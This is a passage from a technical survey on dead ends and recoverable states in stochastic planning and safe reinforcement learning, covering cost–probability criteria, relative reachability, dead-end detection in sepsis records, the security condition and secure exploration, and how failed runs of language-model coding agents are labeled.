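*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) uses a variant, minimum cost given maximum probability. Like the infinite-penalty criterion, it maximizes the chance of success first, but it breaks ties by the average cost of all runs, counting each failed run's cost up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. The two criteria can therefore select different policies. Suppose policies A and B both succeed 90% of the time. A costs 10 when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, while B costs 12 when it succeeds and 5 when it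 fails. The infinite-penalty criterion selects A, since 10 is less than 12. The variant selects B, since A costs 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 on average and B costs 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 5 = 11.3.

A criterion that puts probability strictly first accepts any increase in cost for even a tiny gain in the probability of success. It prefers a policy that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1,000 to one that succeeds 89.9% of the time at a cost of 1. Otsubo considers such policies too conservative and minimizes cost among all policies whose failure probability stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.5, Fast becomes admissible in s0. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, similarly guarantee a minimum probability of success, but minimize the cost of successful runs only. They report that varying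 the guarantee can trace out the full trade-off between success and cost on standard benchmarks. With the alternative they tested, a penalty parameter determined the result, not the safety threshold the operator had asked for. The guarantee is needed because, when only successful runs count towards cost, a policy can lower its measured cost by abandoning every run whose cost becomes high.

Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, use expected utility instead. Each run gets a utility that falls with its cost, plus a fixed bonus if it reaches the goal. The bonus has to exceed the whole range of the cost utility, so that any successful run scores higher than any failed one. A lower-cost policy with a lower chance of success can still be preferred, but only if the ratio of its chance to the other policy's is above bonus / (range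 + bonus). This threshold is 0.9 if the bonus is nine times the range, and it is always above one half because the bonus exceeds the range. The drawback is that the best action may depend on the cost accumulated so far. With their exponential utility, further costs matter less as the accumulated cost grows, and beyond a certain total the best policy is to maximize the chance of success and use cost only to break ties.

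### When there is no single goal

All the measures so far grade the loss of the chance of reaching a given target. They can miss other losses, such as when a robot carries a box across a room as instructed but breaks a vase that the task didn't mention. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) grade the loss over every state that the agent could otherwise have reached.

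Their starting point is P\* with the goal left open. Let reach(x, y) be the best-case chance of ever getting from state x to state y. (They also use a discounted version, in which a state that takes longer to reach counts for less.) A simple penalty is 1 − reach(s, b), where s is the current state and b is a baseline for comparison, such as the starting state. It is 1 after any change that nobody can undo, so a hundred broken vases count the same as one. Relative reachability averages over all the states in the set S instead:

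loss = (1/|S|) × Σ over all y in S of max( reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0 )

For example, three vases that are each intact or broken have eight possible states. With all three vases intact, the agent can reach all eight. After one breaks it can reach four, after two break it can reach two, and after all three break it can reach only one. The loss is 0.5 after the first vase, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. The measure ranks the states sensibly, but the loss is far from proportional to the damage. With a hundred vases, breaking the first still gives a loss of 0.5, and breaking the other 99 adds slightly less than 0.5 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, since people care about some much more than others.

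In one of the small grid worlds used to test the measures, the agent must push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner for good. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer, but the box can still move afterwards. Neither push is exactly reversible, so the simple penalty was at its maximum for both, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

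The choice of baseline also caused problems. In another grid, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a person who will eat it. An agent trained with relative reachability and the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi counts as a loss compared with that state. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start removes that incentive but can create another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The baseline that worked in these grids compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, and follows both cases forward to catch delayed effects. This baseline still fails when doing nothing leads to disaster. If the agent is driving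 a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty.

Relative reachability cannot replace a measure of success. In the five-state example, with R as the baseline, the agent can reach four of the seven states from R: R itself, D, success and failure. If it falls into D, it loses access to R and success, a loss of 2/7. If it finishes the task, it loses access to R, D and failure, a loss of 3/7. The measure therefore rates completing the task as worse than making success impossible. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly subtract the measure, times an adjustable weight, from a reward for the task itself, so that the agent breaks eggs to make an omelette but walks around the vase. The measure makes sense when the aim is to keep options open for purposes nobody has specified yet. For a task with a known target, it combines the loss of access to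 that target with many losses that don't matter. Computing it exactly also requires the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues consider infeasible for anything more complex than a grid world.

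## How to set a threshold for states that are almost lost

In the five-state example, the agent has a single attempt in N, which succeeds with probability 0.02. Suppose the task also had a state W, where the agent's only action, Retry, succeeds with probability 0.02 and otherwise leaves the agent in W. Because the agent can keep trying, P\*(W) is 1 without a step limit, so W is a rescue state. With ten tries left, the chance of success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. The agent needs 35 tries for an even chance of success and 149 for a 95% chance.

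Under the binary definition, N and W are both "not lost", with or without a limit, as long as at least one try remains. Under the value-threshold definition, a state is lost if its success probability is below a chosen cut-off. The table uses a cut-off of 0.05.

| State | Tries left | P\* | Binary verdict | Verdict with cut-off 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 0.02 | not lost | lost |
| W | unlimited | 1 | not lost | not lost |
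| W | 10 | 0.18 | not lost | not lost |
| W | 3 | 0.059 | not lost | not lost |
| W | 2 | 0.040 | not lost | lost |
| D | any | 0 | lost | lost |

A run classed as lost because it is below a cut-off can still succeed, and does so 4% of the time from W with two tries left, whereas a run that is lost in the binary sense cannot, because no action leads out of a dead end. If the cut-off uses V(s) instead of P\*(s), the classification holds only for one agent.

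### A value of exactly −1

Applying a cut-off requires the success probabilities, which Fatemi and colleagues estimate for patients with sepsis by learning from hospital records. Their method uses a copy of the task in which a move into terminal failure earns −1, every other move earns 0, and rewards are not discounted. The rewards of a run then add up to −1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. The value of an action, Q_D\*(s, a), is the expected total if the agent takes a in s and afterwards does its best to avoid failure, so it equals minus the lowest probability of failure achievable after taking a. A state is a dead end exactly when every action in it has a value of −1, however long failure takes to arrive.

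Fatemi and colleagues write the smallest achievable probability of failing after an action as the sum of three probabilities. P_D is the chance that the action leads straight to a dead end, F_D is the chance that it leads straight to failure, and M_D is the chance that it does neither but the run still fails despite perfect play. The security condition uses only P_D and F_D. In the example, Careful has a value of −0.1, all from P_D. Fast has −0.5 and Reckless has −0.98, both entirely from M_D. The wrong action in R has −1.

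The construction assumes that every run ends. With the Wait action from the earlier example, an agent could stay in D forever without failing, so the value of D would be 0 even though success is impossible. The assumption holds for a patient's stay in intensive care and for the run of an agent with a step budget.

A second copy of the task gives +1 for success and 0 for everything else, so the value of an action there, Q_R\*, is the highest achievable probability of success. When every run ends, Q_R\* = 1 + Q_D\*, so the second copy adds no information in theory. In practice both values are estimates with errors, and Fatemi and colleagues raise a flag only when both cross their cut-offs. The approach extends *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), which used an added value function to keep a learning program away from dead ends while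 it explored, including in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

### Some cut-off always separates the dead ends

Fatemi and colleagues prove that some cut-off between −1 and 0 separates every action sure to end in failure from every other action. Actions sure to fail have a value of −1. When the task has finitely many states and actions, the remaining actions have a lowest value, which is above −1, so any cut-off between −1 and that value works. In the original example, that lowest value is −0.98, so −0.99 works. A cut-off of −0.7 doesn't, because it groups Reckless with the actions that are sure to fail.

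The theorem does not give the cut-off's value. Finding it requires the value of the least promising action that could still succeed, and computing that is about as hard as solving the task. The gap between that value and −1 can also be arbitrarily small. If N succeeded once in a million tries, the cut-off would have to be below −0.999999, and values learned from data are not that precise.

With infinitely many states, there may be no gap between −1 and the values of live states. For example, if the probability of success from state k is 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the values of live states come arbitrarily close to −1. Fatemi and colleagues prove their results for discrete states and say that they extend easily to continuous ones, but the result about the gap would then need a further assumption, such as a minimum success probability for all live states. This matters for the sepsis study,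 where 64 continuous numbers describe each patient.

They first tested the method on their grid game, Life-Gate, where each turn in the dead-end region moves the player one cell towards the losing exit with probability 0.7. The learning program saw only the player's position, and they stopped it slightly before it had finished learning. Cut-offs of −0.7 for failure and 0.7 for success identified most states correctly, but learning errors caused some dead ends to be misclassified and put one live corner below the success cut-off. They suggest −0.2 as an early-warning level. Because the game's rules are known, anyone can check each flag against the true answer.

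### Discounting breaks a fixed cut-off

Learning programs usually discount rewards, so later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ, a dead end n steps from failure has a value of −γⁿ⁻¹ instead of −1. If γ is 0.99, a cut-off of −0.7 catches dead ends up to 36 steps from failure, where the value is −0.703, but misses those 37 or more steps away, where the value is −0.696 or higher.

A looser cut-off can flag states that are not dead ends. Catching dead ends 100 steps before failure requires a cut-off of about −0.37, which would also flag H, whose value is −0.5 because it has an even chance of failing on its next move. The discounted value combines how likely failure is with how soon it comes, so no single cut-off can separate the two.

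*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the discount but also assumes that every action has only one possible result and that every run that enters a dead end fails within H steps (here H is a number, not the state H). Failure counts as a cost of 1, so the signs are reversed. From a live state, some sequence of actions avoids failure, so the lowest achievable discounted cost is 0. In a dead end, it is at least γ^(H−1). The paper's rule blocks any action whose discounted cost is γ^H or more, which is 0.366 when γ = 0.99 and H = 100. In theory, any smaller positive cut-off would work just as well, so overestimating H does no harm.

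Random outcomes remove this gap. An action that fails immediately half the time has a cost of 0.5, so the rule blocks it even if it cannot lead to a dead end. In their experiments with simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for each method until the methods were about equally safe, instead of deriving it from H. They used 0.7 in one comparison.

Their experiments also show why it matters whose success probability the cut-off applies to. An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimates risk for the agent that is still learning the task, so it blocks situations that a more skilled agent could handle. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a beginner who drives off a narrow road a few times, decides that narrow roads are dangerous and never learns to drive on them. Their own method estimates risk under a separate policy trained only to avoid danger, which is closer to P\* than to the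 learner's V. They attached both methods to the same trained policy for a simulated robot that has to reach a target. Recovery RL overrode 55% of the policy's actions, with an average reward of 5.5 and a violation rate of 0.116. Their method overrode 28%, with an average reward of 10.6 and a violation rate of 0. With the most complex robot, however, both methods overrode most actions (99% for Recovery RL and 78% for theirs).

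### The sepsis study

Fatemi and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, to study 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records contain 44 measurements for each patient in four-hour steps, over up to 72 hours. The doctors' choice at each step is one of 25 combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network condenses the patient's history into a state, and two others, the D-network and the R-network, estimate Q_D\* and Q_R\* for each treatment. The team trained the networks on 75% of the patients and reported results for a 20% test set with 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

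A treatment gets a red flag if the D-network gives it a value of −0.25 or less and the R-network gives it 0.75 or less. The yellow flag uses looser cut-offs of −0.15 and 0.85. The same rule flags states, using the median value over the 25 treatments. Taken literally, −0.25 means that the patient has at least a 25% chance of dying, which is far from a dead end. The red flag's threshold therefore identifies high-risk states and differs from the theorem's cut-off.

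The values cannot be read literally either. Every training batch contained extra copies of patients' final moves before death, which makes death look more common than it was. The median also differs from P\*, which depends on the best treatment. Fatemi and colleagues chose the median because the best of 25 estimates is the most likely to be badly wrong when some treatments are rare in the data. But if R had 24 wrong treatments and one right one, P\*(R) would be 1, the median value would be −1, and the rule would flag a rescue state as a dead end.

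The cut-offs were chosen by looking at histograms of the estimated values for patients who died and patients who survived. These histograms came from the test set, so the error rates on the same patients are probably somewhat too low. The table gives the share of treatments and states with a red flag at several times before the end of the record.

| Hours before the end | Treatments, patients who died | Treatments, survivors | States, patients who died | States, survivors |
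|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Red flags are rare among survivors, but four hours before the end, 78% of the patients who died had no red flag on their state. Survivors also outnumber patients who died by about nine to one, so even a small error rate among survivors produces many false flags. If the rates at 24 hours held for the whole test set, about 34 patients who died and 16 survivors would have a red flag on their treatment, so about a third of the flagged patients would be survivors. Including yellow flags gives about 64 patients who died and 53 survivors.

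The flags do not establish Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. A treatment given to someone already in a dead end has a value of −1 and is flagged, even though no other treatment would have helped. Whether the treatment did harm depends on the action part of the value drop, which is the difference between the state's value and the treatment's value. Fatemi and colleagues address this in another analysis, where the treatments given had clearly lower estimated values than the best five of the 25 possible treatments. But that comparison relies on the network's estimates for treatments the patients did not receive.

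The study also examined the time around each patient's first flag, red or yellow, in 151 test patients with enough data before and after it. The estimated values of those who died and those who survived were similar up to the flag and diverged afterwards. The values had begun to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, at about the time doctors sharply increased fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Because 77 of these patients survived and 74 died, a first flag in this group is useful as a warning but does not show that the patient was already lost.

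Under the binary definition, a flag was wrong if the patient recovered, but a death doesn't prove that the patient was in a dead end. The record contains only the treatments that the doctors chose, and in a dead end every alternative would have failed too. A flag's duration gives indirect evidence, since a true dead end is permanent. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag for eight hours or more, compared with 0.5% of survivors. This supports a link between long-lasting flags and death, but a patient who stayed near a dead end for that long would be flagged in the same way.

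The definition of death adds to the difficulty. Fatemi and colleagues define it as the last recorded point for any patient who died, including patients whose care was withdrawn. In one patient history they print, the family asked for comfort care only, and the patient died shortly afterwards. That outcome depended partly on the decision to stop treatment, and we can't tell from the data what continued treatment would have done. They did not test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments, and they warn against using the flags to deny anyone treatment.

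### Using the distribution of outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an average can hide rare bad outcomes. Their networks estimate the distribution of the total reward after each treatment. They apply the cut-off to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For α = 0.1, they draw 1,000 values from the estimated distribution and average the lowest 100. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

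With these rewards, the exact CVaR adds less than it might seem. The total is always −1 or 0, so the probability p of failure determines the whole distribution. If p is at least α, the worst share consists entirely of failures and CVaR is −1. Otherwise failures make up p/α of it, so

CVaR = −min(p/α, 1)

With α = 0.1, a CVaR cut-off of −0.5 flags any treatment with at least a 5% probability of failure. The older method's yellow cut-off of −0.15 corresponds to 15%. An exact CVaR would therefore rank treatments in the same order as the average, apart from ties at −1, but with a stricter cut-off. Using these two cut-offs in the Life-Gate game, Killian and colleagues report alarms three steps earlier on average than with the older method. The stricter cut-off alone would account for at least part of that lead.

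Any further gain has to come from better estimates, and these do seem to help. Killian and colleagues applied both methods to 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, 836 of whom died. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which covers all cut-offs and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of survivors from the rest. The older method scored 0.663. Learning the distribution raised the score to 0.774. Keeping the average but adding a penalty that guards against optimistic estimates for treatments rarely seen in the data raised it to 0.769, and the two changes together gave 0.791. The 20% improvement in detection they report is the relative increase in this score, not in the number of patients detected.

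They also report that warnings come 10 hours earlier on average. The next table shows the downside, measured as the share of test patients flagged at least once during their stay. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Method | Flagged among patients who died | Flagged among survivors | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| New method, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
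| New method, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| New method, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| New method, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% |

Flagging every patient would give 13.5% in the last column, so at α = 0.1 a flagged patient is only slightly more likely to die than one picked at random, although the method misses few deaths. The row for α = 1 is the best evidence for the new method, since it flags many more of the patients who died than the older method does, and its flags are about as reliable. The older method also used cut-offs chosen for a different dataset, which may explain part of its high rate of misses.

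### What a cut-off costs

Any cut-off on an imperfect estimate trades false alarms against misses. Killian and colleagues call the usual method of choosing one, comparing histograms, tedious and inexact. They chose their cut-off on a separate validation set, which avoids the earlier study's reuse of test patients, but only 42 patients in that set died. They recommend calculating both error rates for every possible cut-off and letting the person who will use the system choose.

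The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to treat a recoverable state as lost, compared with treating a lost state as recoverable. For a decision to give up, the finite-penalty criterion sets the cut-off on the success probability at c/K, where c is the cost of continuing and K is the penalty for failure. Calling a doctor to the bedside by mistake does much less harm than ending treatment by mistake, so the two decisions need separate thresholds, and the one for the alarm can be far higher.

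A cut-off also exaggerates small differences near the line and hides large ones elsewhere. With a cut-off of 0.05, an action that lowers the probability of success from 0.9 to 0.06 leaves the label unchanged, while one that lowers it from 0.051 to 0.049 changes the label from "not lost" to "lost". It can also be impractical to find out which side of the line a state is on. If the true probability is 0.049, it would take roughly 180,000 independent tries to place the state below the line with 95% confidence. Publishing the estimated probability next to the label lets readers see which states are near the cut-off and apply a different one.

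## How to limit actions that risk a lost state

A cut-off on an action's value either forbids the action or allows it. A program that is still learning a task needs a softer rule, because it can find out whether a risky action is worth taking only by trying it. In 2019, Fatemi and colleagues proposed such a rule, the security condition, which caps how often a policy may take an action and lowers the cap as the action's chance of leading to a dead end rises.

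### The condition and its weak point

The 2021 version, which Fatemi and colleagues wrote for medical treatments, also counts immediate failure. With P_D and F_D again the chances that action a leads straight from state s to a dead end or to failure, the condition for any λ between 0 and 1 is:

if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(a|s) ≤ 1 − λ

If a treatment leads to a dead end (probability P_D) or to death (probability F_D) at least 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The condition is strictest at the largest λ that applies, P_D + F_D, so it caps the probability of choosing each action at 1 − P_D − F_D. The 2019 version uses only P_D instead of the sum.

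The caps are graded, but they depend on a binary classification of each state as a dead end or not. P_D is the total probability of moving into a dead end, so a near-dead end counts as completely safe.

In the five-state example, Careful leads to D with probability 0.1, so the condition caps the probability of choosing Careful at 0.9. Fast leads to H and Reckless leads to N, and neither state is a dead end or a failure, so the condition caps neither action. The condition therefore wrongly allows an agent in s0 to choose Reckless every time and succeed 2% of the time, but not to choose Careful every time and succeed 90% of the time.

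The condition accounts only for the next step. Suppose we removed N from the task and let Reckless lead directly to success with probability 0.02 and to failure with probability 0.98. The chances of success and failure would be the same as before, but F_D would be 0.98, and the 2021 condition would cap the probability of choosing Reckless at 0.02. So whether the condition restricts an action can depend on how many steps the model has between the action and its outcome.

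Looking one step ahead is enough if the agent can still avoid the danger at the next step. In R, for example, the wrong action leads to D, so the condition caps that action at 0 and the agent takes the right one. Looking one step ahead isn't enough for Reckless, because the agent has no other action to choose once it is in N.

### A cap that can be learned

Applying the condition directly would require a list of all the dead ends and the probability of every transition. Fatemi and colleagues avoid this by using Q_D\*(s, a), the failure value that they estimated in the sepsis study. The Bellman equation averages this value over the possible next states, which are of four kinds:

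- A dead end has a value of −1, so dead ends contribute −P_D in total.
- Failure earns −1 on arrival, which contributes −F_D.
- Success contributes 0.
- Any other state contributes its probability times minus the lowest chance of failing from there. These contributions add up to −M_D, where M_D is the chance that the run fails later despite the best play.

Therefore

1 + Q_D\*(s, a) = 1 − P_D − F_D − M_D

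M_D is a probability and cannot be negative, so the left side is never more than 1 − P_D − F_D, which in turn is never more than 1 − λ for any λ that the condition covers. A policy that obeys

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D\*(s, a)

therefore satisfies the security condition for every λ at once. When every run ends, 1 + Q_D\*(s, a) is the best-case chance of success after the action, written Q\*(s, a) earlier. The rule says that a policy should take no action more often than the action could succeed.

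The value cap is stricter than the condition requires, by exactly M_D. In s0, that difference corrects the ranking:

| Action | P_D | F_D | M_D | Cap from the condition | Value cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fast | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reckless | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |

The theorem in the 2021 paper presents the value cap as a way to satisfy the condition, but in this example the cap gives a better worst-case success rate than the condition alone. With correct play in R, the worst policy that obeys the value caps in s0 chooses Careful 48% of the time, Fast 50% and Reckless 2%, and succeeds about 68% of the time. The worst policy that obeys only the condition succeeds 2% of the time.

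The values in the cap need not all be exact. Suppose a program has learned that every dead end has a value of −1, but has only rough values for the live states. If the rough values are never above 0, and no action's value is higher than the Bellman equation gives from the current values of the next states, then each action's value is still at most −P_D − F_D and the security condition still holds. The values of dead ends are easier to learn than those of live states, since a dead end leads only to other dead ends or to failure.

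If the dead ends' values are too high, the guarantee weakens. Suppose learning has brought the value of D down only to −0.8. The wrong action in R, which leads to D for certain, then gets a cap of 0.2 instead of 0. Fatemi and colleagues note that learning with neural networks tends to overestimate values, which produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Such errors set the caps on dangerous actions too high.

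### What a policy can do within the caps

The best policy always chooses Careful in s0, which breaks that action's cap of 0.9. The best policy that complies chooses Careful 90% of the time and Fast 10%, and succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. A policy may always choose the same action in a state only if success can be guaranteed after it. The caps therefore suit a program that is gathering experience better than one that already knows the task.

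At the other extreme, a very poor policy can obey the caps. Suppose a state has one action that is sure to succeed and fifty that each succeed 2% of the time. The cap on each poor action is 0.02, and fifty times 0.02 is 1, so a policy can choose only poor actions and succeed just 2% of the time. This would be a problem for a language-model agent, which can write the same harmful command in many ways. Capping each wording would do little unless someone grouped the wordings and capped their total probability.

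The caps don't limit the risk over a whole run either. If every available action at every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end and is otherwise harmless, the condition caps each action's probability at 0.99, which hardly restricts a policy with two or more actions. Over 100 steps, the chance of entering a dead end is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Limiting this cumulative risk requires a constraint on the failure probability of the whole run, as in Otsubo's method.

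Fatemi and colleagues also prove a matching result for rescue states. If a policy takes each action at least as often as that action's success value Q_R\*, then it favors actions likely to lead to a rescue state or to success. When the probability of that is λ or more, the policy takes the action at least λ of the time. This condition can't serve as a general rule for a policy, because the required minimums can add up to more than 1. If two treatments are both certain to lead to a rescue state, each would have to be chosen 100% of the time. In s0, the minimums are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02, which add up to 1.42. Fatemi and colleagues use the result to help confirm whether a treatment should be avoided.

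### States where no policy complies

The probabilities of a policy's actions add up to 1, so a policy can obey the value caps in a state only if the caps add up to at least 1. They add up to 1.42 in s0 and to exactly 1 in R, where the agent must therefore take the right action every time. No policy can comply in the other three states. Every cap in D is 0, and the only action in N has a cap of 0.02. The only action in H has a cap of 0.5, even though the agent there has an even chance of success and no decision to make.

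In H and N, the security condition gives the same caps as the value cap, 0.5 and 0.02, because the danger is immediate failure and F_D alone produces those caps. The 2019 version counts only dead ends, so it would leave both actions uncapped.

The 2019 theorem applies only where at least one action has a value other than −1, as Fatemi and colleagues state in their slides. This condition excludes D but not N, where the action's value is −0.98. The theorem is still true in N, but it covers only policies that obey the caps, and no policy in N does.

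For exploration, the method needs an actual probability for every action, including in such states. Fatemi and colleagues use the caps as weights, in a policy they call the secure random walk. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), in *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by two of the 2019 authors, give the formula:

η(a|s) = (1 + Q_D(s, a)) / Σ_b (1 + Q_D(s, b))

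Here η is the exploring policy, Q_D is the current estimate of the failure value, and the sum is over every action b available in s. If every action has a value of −1, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the program picks an action uniformly at random. With exact values, η chooses Careful 63% of the time in s0, Fast 35% and Reckless 1.4%, and it always takes the right action in R. It succeeds about 75% of the time, compared with 32% for choosing every action uniformly at random.

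Dividing the caps by their sum lowers the probabilities where the sum is more than 1 and raises them where it is less. In N, the walk takes the only action with probability 1, despite the cap of 0.02. The secure random walk can therefore violate the security condition, although Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri say it always satisfies it. For example, if a state has two actions that each lead to a dead end 80% of the time and to success 20% of the time, the condition caps both at 0.2, but the walk chooses each with probability 0.5.

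This does little harm while a program explores, because the agent's actions in D don't affect the outcome and it has no choice in N. It matters more when someone uses the caps to audit a policy, because a violation in such a state is not evidence against the policy. An audit should count violations only in states where the caps add up to at least 1, and trace any other violation back to the earlier action that led to that state.

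### Exploring a bridge

In their 2019 paper, Fatemi and colleagues tried to solve a problem they call the bridge effect. Some tasks have many dead ends and a first reward far from the start, so a program that explores at random almost never reaches the reward. It also wastes time in dead ends, where it keeps acting without any signal that it has already lost.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri illustrate this with a game in which the agent has to cross a narrow bridge. Any step off the bridge starts a fall of random length, and the agent receives no signal of failure until the fall ends. In a simplified version with two actions at each step, one that moves the agent forward and one that takes it off the bridge, an agent exploring uniformly at random crosses an 11-step bridge on average once in 2,048 attempts, a 15-step bridge once in 32,768, and a 25-step bridge once in about 34 million.

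The secure random walk starts with every failure value at 0, so it treats all actions as equally likely to be safe and at first behaves just like the uniform walk. Each completed fall lowers the values of the states near its end, and repeated falls spread the low values back to the step that left the bridge. The agent then becomes less likely to take that step and gets further across. The forward action keeps its cap of 1 because its value depends on the best action at the next step, which still has a value of 0.

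It matters that the caps assume the best play afterwards. If they used the exploring agent's own success probability, V, the first forward step on the 25-step bridge would get a cap of about one in 17 million, because a random walker is almost sure to fall later. No program could distinguish that from zero by trial and error. In a related result, Zhang and colleagues prove that estimating risk for their blocking rule under a policy that avoids danger as well as possible lets the learner explore at least as many states as Recovery RL does, without weakening the protection against dead ends.

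The program learns the task separately, using a second set of values based on the actual rewards. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri state a theorem that these values converge to the correct ones if the task has finitely many states and actions, the exploring policy satisfies the security condition and keeps returning to every state that isn't a dead end, and the values start at 0. The program doesn't need to explore dead ends thoroughly because, in a task that rewards only success, their true value is 0, the same as the starting value.

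This requirement also explains why a cap may be preferable to a ban during learning. The program has to keep trying actions that might succeed, including poor ones, before it can know how good they are. With exact values, the cap reduces an action's probability to zero only if the action is sure to fail. (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri do describe a variant that excludes actions beyond a threshold altogether.)

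The walk was compared with three common exploration methods, each combined with Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimates of how good actions are after each move. The ε-greedy method picked a random action 10% of the time and otherwise took the one with the highest estimated value. Boltzmann exploration favored actions with higher estimated values, and count-based exploration favored actions the program had tried less often.

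| Method | Bridge lengths | Episodes needed to learn the task |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, Boltzmann and count-based | 11, 13, 15 | may run to millions |
| Secure random walk | 11, 15, 20, 25 | under 3,000 at length 25 |

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri say that standard Q-learning may need tens of millions of episodes where the secure walk needs fewer than 3,000, but the longest bridge they report for the standard methods has length 15. They also say that all three standard methods were slower at length 13 than at length 15, which is presumably a slip, since the longer bridge should be harder.

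Another test at length 11 mixed the secure walk with greedy play, in which the program takes the action that currently looks best for the task. The share of secure exploration ranged from 20% to 100%, and the program learned fastest at 100%, so the advantage came from the exploration. In the 2019 paper, Fatemi and colleagues also extended the method to neural networks and compared it with standard methods on Montezuma's Revenge.

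The bridge results are good evidence that avoiding dead ends speeds up learning in a task full of them, but weak evidence that the learned values measure the remaining chance of success. Badly calibrated values would also speed up learning if they pushed the agent away from the edge. In the game as described, only the length of the fall is random, so the correct caps are all 0 or 1, and the game doesn't test intermediate caps such as the 0.9 and 0.5 in the five-state example.

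### Feasible and catastrophic states

In 2019, Irpan and colleagues called a state catastrophic if success from it is impossible and feasible if success is still possible. This is the binary definition of recoverability under other names. Fatemi and colleagues point out that this classification has a different purpose from the security condition. Irpan and colleagues wanted to evaluate and rank learned policies, whereas the security condition is meant to identify particular actions to avoid.

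The method learns the labels by positive-unlabeled classification, in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative. Every action in a successful run must have been feasible, since success followed. An action in a failed run may have been catastrophic, or it may have been harmless and a later mistake caused the failure. No action before the last one in a failed run is therefore certain to be a negative example, so catastrophic actions in the middle of a run are hard to identify.

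The classification has no counterpart to the rescue state. In the five-state example, Careful, Fast and Reckless would all get the same label, since each can lead to success, so a score based only on those labels could not separate the best action in s0 from the worst. The security condition has nearly the same problem because it also treats N as safe, and only the M_D term in the value cap corrects this.

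Irpan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on a policy's performance, but Fatemi and colleagues criticize this bound. If outcomes are random, dangers are common and runs are long, it falls below zero and is uninformative. Irpan and colleagues tested their method on robotic tasks and the Atari game Pong, where, according to Fatemi and colleagues, the problem did not show up.

In a deterministic task, the differences between the approaches mostly disappear. Each action either keeps success possible or rules it out, so the value cap is 1 for a feasible action and 0 for a catastrophic one, and M_D is always 0. A policy obeys the caps exactly when it never takes a catastrophic action, which is possible from any state that isn't already lost.

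## How to label a language-model agent's run as recoverable or lost

The methods described so far need the rules of the task or enough data to learn values from. A researcher studying a coding agent at a command line usually has only the record of what the agent did. Researchers label the states in such a record by reading the finished run and judging where it was lost, by working out from the environment's code what can still happen, or by restarting the agent several times from a state and checking whether any attempt succeeds. These methods can label the same state differently because they test different things.

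### Reading finished runs

Zhao and colleagues chose to read. Their 1,184 failed runs came from seven language models, each combined with three scaffolds (the programs that pass a model's commands to the terminal and return the output). The tasks were 89 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that scores only the final state of the machine. In each failed run, the annotators marked up to three steps:

- The decisive error is the mistake that determined the failure, which need not be the first mistake in the run.
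- Lock-in is the point after which they saw no correct recovery.
- The first visible sign is the step where the output first shows that something is wrong. It can come before lock-in, and some runs never show one.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the labels with supporting evidence. Two people then read the complete run, checked the evidence and settled any disagreement by discussion. Their weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people always agree, was at least 0.94 on the three steps. This may somewhat overstate how reliable the labels are, since both readers apparently worked from the same draft. Even independent readers can agree that a run is lost when it is still recoverable.

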